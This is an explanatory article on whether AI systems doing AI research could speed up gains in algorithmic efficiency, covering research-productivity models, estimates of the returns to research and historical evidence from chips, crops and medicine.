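# Diminishing returns to research effort in algorithmic efficiency

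## What are algorithmic efficiency gains, and what do sceptics doubt?

In artificial intelligence, algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It rises when researchers find better ways to build and train models. Progress in AI comes partly from these gains and partly from buying more and faster chips.

Until recently, human researchers found nearly all the improvements. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper by academics, policy researchers and staff of AI companies, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that research staff at the leading companies now hand core tasks to teams of AI systems. This gives some practical importance to an old theoretical question, which is whether progress would keep speeding up if AI systems did the research that makes AI systems more efficient. It might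 instead slow down, because each further gain could require so much more effort than the last that even a very large number of AI researchers could not keep up the pace of progress.

### Efficiency and effective compute

Suppose a company once needed 100 units of computation to train a model to a certain test score and now needs 25. Algorithmic efficiency has risen by a factor of 4, or two doublings, the first cutting the requirement from 100 to 50 and the second from 50 to 25. Researchers measure gains as ratios because absolute savings are misleading. A further fall from 25 to 6.25 would also be a factor of 4, although it would save only 18.75 units, compared with 75 for the earlier fall.

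The company can also keep using 100 units and get a model as good as one that would have taken 400 units with the old methods. Researchers call the 400 units the company's effective compute, meaning its physical computation multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. If the company also doubles its physical computation to 200 units, its effective compute reaches 800. This measure puts chips and ideas on one scale, so a forecaster can ask how far new ideas alone could improve AI with a fixed stock of chips.

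The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading. In an opinion essay for the newsletter of Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, the writer includes better training data as well as better algorithms in these gains, and suspects that data may account for most of them. The essay's examples range from the field's move to the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, to simply filtering the text a model trains on.

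Effective compute is also a simplification. Multiplying by 4 assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of computation on small and large models, which is not true of some methods. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, raises a different problem. The Epoch AI essay points out that distillation reduces the computation needed to match a capability level the larger model has already reached, but does not let a developer go beyond that level with the same amount of computation. A company whose factor of 4 came from distillation could not treat its 100 units as 400 when trying to build the world's best model.

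### Training a model and running it

A developer trains a model once, but the finished model uses computation every time somebody asks it a question, a stage called inference. Training efficiency is how little computation it takes to produce a model of a given ability, and inference efficiency is how little it takes to run one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, follow the usual practice of defining algorithmic efficiency by the training requirement alone.

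Many improvements raise both training and inference efficiency, though by different amounts. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of a method that achieves the same performance with a model half the size. The smaller model needs half the computation to run, so inference efficiency doubles. Training takes half the computation for each piece of data, and it also needs only half the data, because developers get the best results when they scale model size and training data together. Training therefore takes a quarter of the computation, which means training efficiency doubles twice.

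Other techniques, such as quantization, which stores a model's internal numbers with less precision, are meant specifically to reduce the cost of running a model. Eth and Davidson also put distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, in this group. But distillation can look like a gain in training efficiency when analysts count only the computation used to train the small model, not the large one.

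The distinction between training and inference efficiency matters once AI systems do research. If inference efficiency improves so that each AI researcher needs half the computation, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. Better training efficiency instead lets the company build a more capable researcher, and nobody has a good way to work out how many additional researchers that extra ability is worth. Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates of the returns to AI research effort are nonetheless based on training efficiency, and that the returns may differ for inference efficiency.

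Doing old tasks more cheaply is also different from doing new ones. Eth and Davidson compare two models that the AI company OpenAI released after GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly cheaper and faster, while GPT-4 was more capable. In their view, new abilities have done far more than lower costs to make AI useful, which suggests that a measure of efficiency alone misses part of the progress. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) similarly observes that a theoretical model in which only efficiency improves describes an explosion of labour, with ever more workers of the same quality. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer.

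### Linear, exponential and super-exponential growth

Forecasts about AI often turn on the shape of a growth curve, and in ordinary speech "exponential" covers several different shapes. Here are three paths for algorithmic efficiency, each starting at 1 and each reaching 2 after a year:

| Growth | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
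| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Super-exponential | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, so its percentage rate falls, in this example from 100% in the first year to 25% in the fourth. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year, so its rate stays constant, here at 100%. In super-exponential growth the percentage rate rises, here from 100% to 400%, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

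These terms describe how the growth rate changes over time, not how high it is. A technology that improves tenfold every year grows exponentially. One that improves by 2%, then 3%, then 4% grows super-exponentially over those years, even though it improves far more slowly. Fast progress in AI is therefore not evidence of acceleration by itself, and slow early progress would not rule acceleration out.

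Super-exponential growth also has a milder and a more extreme form, which Ord thinks much of the recent modelling has conflated. In the extreme form, each doubling might take half as long as the last, so that successive doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on. The total never reaches 24 months, so in theory efficiency would pass every finite level within two years. In the milder form, doublings might take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on (12 divided by one, two, three, four). Each is still shorter than the last, but the total grows without limit, so efficiency never becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Something would stop the process first, but how much progress would come before that is an open question.

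### The argument for acceleration

The classic statement of optimism about the pace of progress is Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The argument relies on this step repeating, so that the first machine builds a second, which is better at building machines and so builds a third.

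Recent versions of the argument require only that AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, whereas earlier versions required a machine that surpasses everyone at everything. Many recent versions also cover only software, partly because a company can deploy a better program almost immediately, while better chips take years of design, manufacturing and construction.

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers, each as good as a human expert. They find a way to halve the computation each of them needs, so the same chips can now run 2,000. If the 2,000 find the next halving sooner than the 1,000 found the first, and the 4,000 after them are faster still, progress accelerates even though the company hasn't bought any chips or hired anyone. This is called a software intelligence explosion, which means self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software alone,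 with computing hardware and human labour held fixed.

A single jump in pace would fall short of that. Eth and Davidson expect one in any case when AI systems can do all of the research, because the computation used to train such a system would then be enough to run a very large number of copies. If the jump shortened the doubling time of efficiency from a year to three months, and it then stayed at three months, growth would be steeper, with large consequences, but still exponential. The disputed claim is that the doubling time would keep shrinking after the jump.

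Chan and colleagues argue that the number of researchers matters because progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had only a tenth of their present researchers. They infer that a great increase in researchers could plausibly speed it up. This argument has some force, but adding researchers need not speed progress as much as removing them would slow it. Existing researchers may have already taken up the best ideas, or there may be no machines free to test new ones.

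### Three grounds for doubt

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) writes that many people have come to question Good's "unquestionably". The weak point is the step from more researchers to faster progress, and sceptics make three separate claims about it.

Sceptics argue first that later gains are harder to find, because researchers tend to pick the easy ideas first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls this the "fishing out" effect and reports it in virtually every field that anyone has studied. The further a technology has come, the more effort it takes to keep improving it at the same rate. In the most extreme version of the argument, which Yudkowsky sets out without endorsing it, good ideas are so thinly spread across a vast space of possible ones that millions of minds as able as the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly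 more than one such mind. AI research would then hardly repay the cost of running the researchers.

Sceptics also argue that many researchers working at once get in each other's way, an effect that economists call "stepping on toes". A thousand people working for one year will probably achieve less than a hundred working for ten, although the total time is the same. Some will duplicate each other's discoveries, and others will have to wait for a colleague's result, because some research has to happen in sequence. Crowding would occur even if ideas never became harder to find, because it depends on how many people are working at once and not on how much has already been discovered. It is a particular problem for the optimistic argument, in which the number of researchers multiplies within months. AI systems doing research may be less affected than people. Eth and Davidson suggest that a system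 could work out a research plan and then copy itself, so that every member of the team would start with the same plan.

The remaining claim is that computation is necessary both to learn whether an idea works and to benefit from it. Researchers can't know whether a new training method is better until they train a model with it, and the results of small trials can be misleading. The Epoch AI essay cites a researcher who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and who said that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Other ideas look poor at small scale but work at large scale. Training a model to reason at length before it answers might have been a waste of time on the small models of 2019, but it became important on much larger ones.

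How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that if thinking cannot easily replace experiments, total research effort has a ceiling that adding researchers cannot raise. This is a harsher limit than fishing out or crowding, which make an extra researcher less useful but not useless. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms have in the past reduced the compute that experiments need, so fixed hardware would allow more and more of them. Their reply works only if useful experiments do not have to grow in step with the models they are meant to improve.

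### Why the dispute is about amounts

It is tempting to think that the argument for acceleration fails as soon as ideas get harder to find. It does not, and the imaginary company shows why. Let its 1,000 AI researchers take 12 months over the first doubling of efficiency, and let each doubling allow the chips to run twice as many researchers. Leave crowding and shortages of computation aside for the moment. What happens next depends on how much more work each doubling takes than the one before it:

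| Work for each doubling, compared with the previous one | Months for the first four doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | Super-exponential |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Exponential |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Slower than exponential |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but progress still speeds up in the top row because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.

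The other two sceptical claims change how long the doublings take without changing how hard the ideas are to find. Suppose each doubling is as difficult as in the top row, but because of crowding, twice as many researchers get only 1.5 times as much done. The extra output then exactly matches the extra work, so every doubling takes 12 months. If the company has instead run out of computation for experiments, so that additional researchers contribute nothing, the doublings take 12, 18, 27 and 40.5 months, as slow as in the bottom row.

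Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion and those who find one plausible agree that research into algorithmic efficiency has diminishing returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats diminishing returns as the obstacle to an explosion, but finds that progress still accelerates if the returns to research are high enough. Eth and Davidson, who think an explosion is plausible, also assume in their model that easy ideas run out. Evidence that each gain takes more effort than the last therefore doesn't rule out acceleration. To do that, sceptics have to show that the required effort rises too fast for a growing AI workforce to keep up, or that more researchers are of little use without more computation.

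Cunningham and colleagues stress that acceleration may not last, since the feedback can weaken when an input runs short. They expect "growth spurts", in which AI systems rapidly improve the parts of the work that suit them and are then held back by the parts that do not.

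## How much progress does extra research effort buy?

Economists have a standard formula for weighing growth in research effort against the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Charles I. Jones introduced it in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) to explain total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that does not come from adding workers or equipment. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that researchers have since used versions of it for particular technologies, such as computer hardware, and for agricultural and medical innovation. Many forecasts of a software intelligence explosion apply it to AI.

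For algorithmic efficiency, the formula is:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, and its growth rate is the proportion by which it rises each year. E is research effort, the combined input of human researchers, AI researchers and the computation they use for experiments. A higher value of the constant θ (theta) makes progress faster throughout but does not change whether it speeds up or slows down.

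The exponent β (beta) measures idea difficulty. If effort stays the same, each doubling of efficiency, A, multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). The growth rate therefore falls by 29% with each doubling if β is 0.5, and by half if β is 1. If β were zero, ideas would never get harder to find, and a team of fixed size could sustain exponential growth indefinitely, as in some earlier models of economic growth. β is a net figure because past discoveries can also make later ones easier, for example by giving researchers better tools. If that effect were stronger, β would be negative.

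The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding. Doubling research effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, which is 2 when λ is 1 but only 1.52 when λ is 0.6. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 0.75 for technology in general, so having 100 times as many researchers would speed up progress about as much as having the original researchers work 30 times as fast.

The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β. The examples below set λ to 0.6 and β to either 0.75, which gives an r of 0.8, or 0.5, which gives an r of 1.2. These values are illustrations, not estimates.

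### Fixed, growing and suddenly increased effort

Suppose a company keeps the same number of researchers and the same computers for many years. Erdil and colleagues solve the formula for any path of effort, and when effort is fixed their solution becomes:

A^β = (starting value of A)^β + β · θ · E^λ · t

where t is the time since the start. The right-hand side rises by the same amount every year, so in the long run A grows in proportion to t^(1/β). This is a power law, which is slower than exponential growth. With β at 0.5, A eventually grows with the square of time, so doubling the time spent on research quadruples efficiency. The team does add more to A each year in absolute terms, but the percentage gain keeps falling. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 17 and 24 months. With β at 0.75 they take 20 and 34 months.

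Growing effort can make up for this. If effort grows at a steady rate g_E, it pushes the growth rate of A up by λ · g_E a year, in proportional terms. At the same time, the rise in A pulls its own growth rate down by β · g_A, where g_A is the growth rate of A. The two balance when:

g_A = (λ/β) · g_E = r · g_E

Efficiency then grows exponentially, at r times the growth rate of effort. If effort doubles every year, efficiency doubles every 15 months when r is 0.8 and every 10 months when r is 1.2. Efficiency tends to return to this growth rate. If it grows faster, progress slows because ideas get harder more quickly than effort can compensate for, and if it grows more slowly, rising effort speeds it up again.

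This means exponential progress is possible with r well below 1, as long as research effort keeps growing exponentially. A long record of steady efficiency gains therefore doesn't show that ideas have stayed equally easy to find, or that the gains would continue if companies stopped hiring researchers and buying chips.

A one-time increase in research effort raises the growth rate only temporarily. Suppose the company with a fixed team suddenly gets ten times as much research effort. With λ at 0.6, the growth rate rises about fourfold, since 10^0.6 is 3.98. It then falls, because the larger team uses up the easier ideas sooner. The growth rate returns to its original level once A has risen by a factor of 10^r, which is 6.3 when r is 0.8 and 15.8 when r is 1.2.

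How long the growth rate takes to fall back depends on the original pace. If efficiency was growing at a rate equivalent to one doubling a year, it would return to that rate after about 17 months with r at 0.8, and after about 26 months with r at 1.2. The original team would have raised efficiency only 2.1-fold in those 17 months, or 3.1-fold in those 26 months. So the company keeps a large gain in the level of efficiency, but it has to increase effort again to keep the faster pace.

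*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates how much research effort would have to increase for technological progress in general to be ten times as fast for a decade. With λ at 0.75, effort would first have to jump 21.5-fold, then grow by 40% a year, compared with 4% a year without AI. Together, the jump and the growth would raise research effort about 620-fold over the decade. Most of the increase comes from the continued growth, which is necessary because ideas become harder to find more quickly when progress is faster.

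Many inventions help their inventors, but only once. The same paper gives the example of the Xerox 914, a 1959 photocopier that saved researchers trips to the library. Xerox's own staff could work slightly faster on the next photocopier, but this feedback loop was far too weak to keep progress accelerating.

### AI researchers on fixed hardware

AI systems that do research create a stronger feedback loop, because a rise in efficiency lets the same chips do more research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers the simplest case, in which AI systems do all the research and experiments need no computation of their own. A then stands for the amount of human-equivalent research that a given amount of computation can produce. With a fixed stock of computation c, research effort is c · A. Putting this into the formula gives:

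growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as A rises. If β is larger, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls as A rises. Growth is exponential only if the two are equal, a case Epoch AI treats as too unlikely to discuss at length.

Comparing the work each doubling requires with the work the researchers can do gives the same result. With β at 0.75, each doubling of efficiency requires 1.68 times as much work as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers are available, but because of crowding they get only 1.52 times as much done, so each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last. With β at 0.5, the required work rises only 1.41-fold, so each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. The table shows how these small differences build up when the first doubling takes a year.

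| Doubling of efficiency | Months it takes if r = 0.8 | Months it takes if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 5th | 18 | 9 |
| 11th | 34 | 6 |
| 21st | 96 | 3 |

When r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times add up to a finite total of about 15 times the first. If the first doubling takes a year, efficiency would in theory become infinite after about 15 years. The acceleration is gradual, however. A thousandfold gain takes about seven and a half years, and by then the doubling time has only halved.

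With r at 0.8, progress slows over time, but a thousandfold gain still takes just under 17 years. A team of fixed size with the same β and the same 12-month first doubling would need about 264 years. A feedback loop too weak to accelerate progress can still produce very large gains, so evidence that r is below 1 would not show that automating research makes little difference.

The value of r also doesn't determine by itself how fast progress accelerates. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.25, r would still be 1.2, but the doubling times would add up to about 29 times the first one, instead of 15 times with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5. The speed depends on the gap between λ and β and on the initial pace. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r is between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and no other bottleneck appears, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years. With λ at 0.6 and β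 at 0.5, the same rise would take more than 13 years in our example. Matching their estimate requires a wider gap between the exponents, a much faster start, or both.

The threshold of 1 also depends on what A measures, and Epoch AI cautions that it does not apply exactly when r is estimated from training efficiency. For example, if every gain came from halving a model's size, each halving would raise training efficiency fourfold but let the company run only twice as many copies. Research effort would then rise with the square root of training efficiency, and r would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate.

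There is also some evidence for a lower threshold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), by a different Jones, in which ten times more computation in training made up for about 15 times less at run time on a simple board game. If AI research worked the same way, r would have to exceed only about 0.85. Both calculations leave out the option of building more capable researchers instead of running more copies, which could lower the threshold further.

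### Estimating returns from the historical record

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but the formula gives a simple way to estimate r. On a steady growth path, efficiency grows r times as fast as research effort, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If effort doubled every 12 months and efficiency every 10, r would be 1.2.

Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. It is exact if effort and efficiency have both been growing exponentially for a long time. If the growth rate of effort has recently changed, the ratio can be badly wrong until efficiency has had time to respond.

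For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so the true r is 1.2. Effort has doubled every ten years for a long time, and then companies start doubling it every year. Five years later, effort is 32 times as high, but efficiency has risen only 2.9-fold. Dividing the growth rates gives an r of 0.31, about a quarter of the true value. After ten years, the ratio is still only 0.57. If effort instead stops growing, the ratio overestimates r. Efficiency keeps rising because the existing researchers keep working, but effort growth is zero, so the ratio becomes infinite.

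The error shrinks faster when λ is large, because efficiency then responds more strongly to new effort. Cunningham and colleagues think that algorithmic progress has historically been steady enough to make the ratio a reasonable benchmark. They do not expect this to last if AI systems start to speed up their own development. A surge of AI research effort would at first lower the measured ratio, even if the true returns to research had not changed.

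The ratio also gives no separate values for λ and β, although both affect how large a temporary speed-up would be and how quickly acceleration would build. Estimating them separately requires at least four measurements of efficiency at different times and a record of research effort between them. Erdil and colleagues add that even this minimum assumes a smooth process, while real progress comes partly in jumps. How a researcher models the random part of progress can change the estimates substantially.

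Deciding what counts as effort is difficult too. For the efficiency of chess programs, one could count only the people who work on the best programs, or everyone who researches game-playing software. A narrow group in a new field often starts very small and grows very quickly, so counting only that group lowers the estimate of r. Other inputs, such as faster computers for experiments or ideas from neighbouring fields, are easy to miss. Erdil and colleagues often find that no available measure of effort explains the path of efficiency significantly better than a model in which effort has no effect (λ = 0). They present this as a problem with the data, and it does not show that research effort is useless.

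Cunningham and colleagues propose combining several inputs by weighting each one's growth by its share of spending. If a company spends 40% of its research budget on staff and 60% on computation, and these grow at 50% and 100% a year, total effort grows at 80%. The method assumes that the company divides its budget well, so that the last dollar spent on staff adds as much as the last dollar spent on computation. It also requires spending figures that AI companies mostly do not publish.

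### Can many weak researchers replace a strong one?

The formula treats research effort as a single quantity, so if a less able researcher contributes a tenth as much as an expert, ten of them are worth one expert. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Karthik Tadepalli) objects that this absurdly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of students could outdo him, no number of copies of a mediocre AI system could either.

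A 1999 chess game is a small piece of evidence for his view. Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, beat a team of tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move after four world-class players had suggested options. It was only one game, and voting is a poor way to organise a team, but it shows that having more people does not automatically make up for a difference in ability.

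Tadepalli's alternative divides research into many tasks, some of which AI systems can do and some of which only people can do. Greater efficiency supplies more AI labour for the tasks AI systems can already do, while greater capability lets them take over tasks that only people could do before. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one cannot fully make up for doing less of another. If they cannot replace each other at all and people still have to do a tenth of them, all the human researchers can concentrate on that tenth. Research effort can then rise to at most ten times its original level, however many AI systems do the rest. For progress to keep accelerating, the share of tasks that only people can do has to keep shrinking fast enough.

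Greater capability without greater efficiency is not enough either. AI systems could do more of the tasks, but the company would have to spread the same chips over all of them. The total supply of AI labour would not grow, and progress would slow as it does for a human team of fixed size. Tadepalli concludes that acceleration requires sufficient returns on both efficiency and capability, and that the lower of the two determines the long-run result. An r above 1 for efficiency would then be necessary for a software intelligence explosion, but would no longer guarantee one.

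His model keeps part of the assumption. Within a single task, it still treats doing the work outstandingly well as equivalent to doing it adequately at lower cost. He considers this more plausible for one task than for research as a whole. That seems right for routine coding but less obvious for choosing which ideas to pursue.

Cunningham and colleagues also treat quality and quantity as interchangeable, but try to estimate the rate of exchange. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score based on many benchmarks. From earlier research, they estimate that one additional ECI point is equivalent to about 16% to 35% more copies of the same system. They consider this range weak because the research is out of date and the calculation combines two studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

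### Do λ and β stay constant?

The formula also assumes that its exponents will be the same for future AI systems as they were for past human researchers. There are reasons to expect changes in either direction.

Crowding may be less severe among AI systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an argument by Ekerdt and Wu (2024) that about half of what looks like crowding among human researchers is a decline in their average ability. The most able people tend to go into research first, so a growing field has to recruit people who are less suited to it. Copies of an AI system are all equally able. If this raised λ from 0.6 to 0.8 while β stayed at 0.75, r would rise from 0.8 to 1.07, and progress would slowly accelerate instead of slowly fading.

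Returns could also fall if AI systems improve only part of the training process. Cunningham and colleagues consider training with two necessary steps. Suppose each step takes 50 units of computation, and AI systems are good at improving only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Even if the step required no computation at all, the total would still be 50, so overall efficiency could at most double. An estimate of r based on the early gains would make further progress look much easier than it would be.

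The algorithms themselves also impose a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, its efficiency can at most double. The formula has no such ceiling, so it allows efficiency to become infinite when r is above 1. It can describe acceleration over some range, but not where that range ends.

The shape of the formula may be wrong as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits the economist Phil Trammell with a variant in which the growth rate depends on the logarithm of effort:

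growth rate = θ · ln(E)

The reasoning is that researchers in a growing field take on the easily divided work first. Eventually, another researcher can do almost nothing useful until the next experiment finishes. In effect, λ keeps falling as effort rises.

The two versions give similar results for small increases in effort but very different results for very large ones. If both start with a λ of 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate 1.52-fold in Jones's version and 1.42-fold in the logarithmic one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a ten-million-fold rise in research effort, starting from a λ of 0.75. The growth rate becomes about 13 times as high in the logarithmic version and about 178,000 times as high in Jones's version, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find in the latter.

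This difference could decide whether a software intelligence explosion is possible. Trammell's variant leaves out idea difficulty, and on its own it still allows AI researchers on fixed hardware to speed up progress, though efficiency would never become infinite. With any positive β, however, the acceleration eventually stops. If λ starts at 0.6 and β is 0.5, the growth rate peaks after efficiency has risen by only about 40%, then declines. Under Jones's formula, the same values would produce steady acceleration.

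## What happened to the returns on research outside AI?

AI companies publish little about how much effort goes into their research. Older fields have better records, some going back several decades, and economists have used these to work out how the returns to research change over time. The best-known attempt, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), concludes that ideas are getting harder to find in every area it examines. Charles I. Jones, who co-wrote it, introduced the formula that many AI forecasts now use.

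These results support the sceptics' mildest claim, that returns to research diminish. They give much less support to the claim that returns diminish too fast for progress to accelerate, because the rate of decline varies enormously between fields. Research on computer chips, the best-known example, had very high returns.

### Counting researchers and results

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 1,000 researchers improve a product by 10% a year, and a few decades later the same improvement takes 5,000 researchers, research productivity has fallen fivefold.

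In the longer working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divide spending on research and development by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree, rather than counting people. The result, which they call the effective number of researchers, is the number of researchers the money could have hired. This measure includes spending on equipment and materials, and it gives less weight to less able researchers if they earn less.

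"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" challenged an assumption in many theories of economic growth, that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing exponentially. In Jones's formula, this means idea difficulty, β, is zero. The economist Paul Romer used the assumption in an influential 1990 model, mainly for mathematical convenience. Jones objected in 1995 that the number of American scientists and engineers in research had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, while economic growth had not sped up anywhere near as much.

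Defenders of the assumption replied that a growing economy makes more kinds of products, so the additional researchers might be spread across them, with no more researchers per product than before. Figures for the whole economy cannot settle this, so Bloom and colleagues looked at individual technologies.

### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern called Moore's law. This is steady growth of around 35% a year. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers producing that growth rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

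In farming, Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of American crop yields with spending on research to improve them. Average yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. From 1969 to 2009, research effort on corn seed rose 23-fold while the growth of corn yields slowed, so research productivity fell 52-fold. Including research on protecting crops from weeds and pests reduces the fall to 12-fold. For cotton, including that research turns the fall into a slight rise.

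Medicine is harder to measure. Measured by new drugs approved in the United States, research productivity fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered to a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues estimated the years of life saved by the decline in deaths and divided this by the number of published clinical trials. The result rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, reaching more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people per trial in 1985, then fell to just over one year by 2006. They suggest that in some fields ideas become easier to find before they become harder to find.

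"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity across the American economy using growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth not due to extra workers or equipment. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. At that pace, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the economy has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the publicly traded companies the paper examined.

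### Why chips had high returns

Research productivity can fall quickly because each improvement makes the next one much harder, or because the field is making many improvements, so these declines don't directly measure how quickly ideas become harder to find. To separate the two causes, Bloom and colleagues divide the annual fall in research productivity by the annual growth of the technology, which gives β. The table lists some of the values from the 2017 version of their paper, along with the increase in research effort that each implies.

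| Field | Period | Annual fall in research productivity | β | Effort needed to keep the same growth rate after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| Sales of publicly traded companies | three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| Cotton (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 3.4% | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 | 11 times |
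| Corn (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 7.2 | 147 times |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet chips have the lowest β of any field in the table. Each doubling of transistor counts made the next one only about 15% harder. The total fall was large because transistor counts doubled more than 21 times in 43 years, while crop yields did not double much more than once over the same period.

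Bloom and colleagues assume no crowding (λ = 1), so the returns to research, r, are equal to 1/β. For chips, r is 5, so each doubling of research effort led to about five doublings of transistor numbers. For the whole economy, r is 0.29, so doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 23%. A lower λ would not change the figure for chips. If λ were 0.75, the same history would imply a β of 0.15, and λ/β would still be 5.

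Transistor numbers therefore grew at a steady exponential rate for four decades, even though research productivity fell 18-fold, because research effort rose enough to compensate. Jones's formula with a β of 0.2 implies that if the industry had kept research effort at its 1971 level, transistor numbers would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014, instead of about three-million-fold. By then, each doubling would have taken nearly eight years.

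An r of 5 is also far above 1, the threshold for acceleration when a technology does its own research. But people designed the chips, so better chips did not automatically produce more researchers, and growth stayed exponential. The 18-fold figure is not evidence against a software intelligence explosion. If more efficient AI systems supplied all the research effort, progress in algorithmic efficiency would accelerate with the β of chips and slow down with the β of corn or of the whole economy.

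The value for chips depends on what one measures. Halving the width of a transistor lets four times as many fit in the same area, so an engineer who measured width would see half as many doublings. β would then be 0.4 and r would be 2.5, which is still well above 1.

### Percentages or absolute gains?

The longest critique of the study centres on its choice of unit. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue that Bloom and colleagues never establish what an idea is. For chips, Bloom and colleagues assume that an idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose rather than fell. The number of transistors on a chip was growing about 1.2 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with only 18 times as many researchers, so by that measure each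 researcher was about 64,000 times as productive.

The economist Brad DeLong had raised a similar doubt about the working paper. In *Should-Read*, DeLong (2017) agreed that research was becoming harder when measured in percentages, but asked why that should be the benchmark. A book from the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries, gives an example in which a constant research effort adds the same amount to crop yields every year. As yields rise, their growth rate slows from 1.5% to 1%. Bloom and colleagues would say that ideas have become harder to find, while their critics would say that the researchers are achieving as much as ever.

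Bloom and colleagues concede part of this, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Percentages suit their purpose of testing theories of exponential growth.

Jones's formula covers both ways of counting. If λ is 1, the percentage gain per researcher is proportional to A^(−β), and the absolute gain per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β). With β at 0.2, the percentage gain falls as the technology improves, while the absolute gain rises. Guzey and colleagues' 64,000-fold rise and Bloom and colleagues' 18-fold fall therefore reflect the same β.

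The absolute gain per researcher also helps show whether a technology would accelerate if it did its own research. Without crowding, the technology would speed up if β is below 1, when the absolute gain rises, and slow down if β is above 1, when the gain falls. β is below 1 for chips and above 1 for crops. Crop yields have grown by roughly the same absolute amount each year, while seed research effort has risen between 6-fold and 23-fold, depending on the crop. Each researcher therefore adds fewer bushels or pounds per acre than before, so the finding for seed research holds under either definition.

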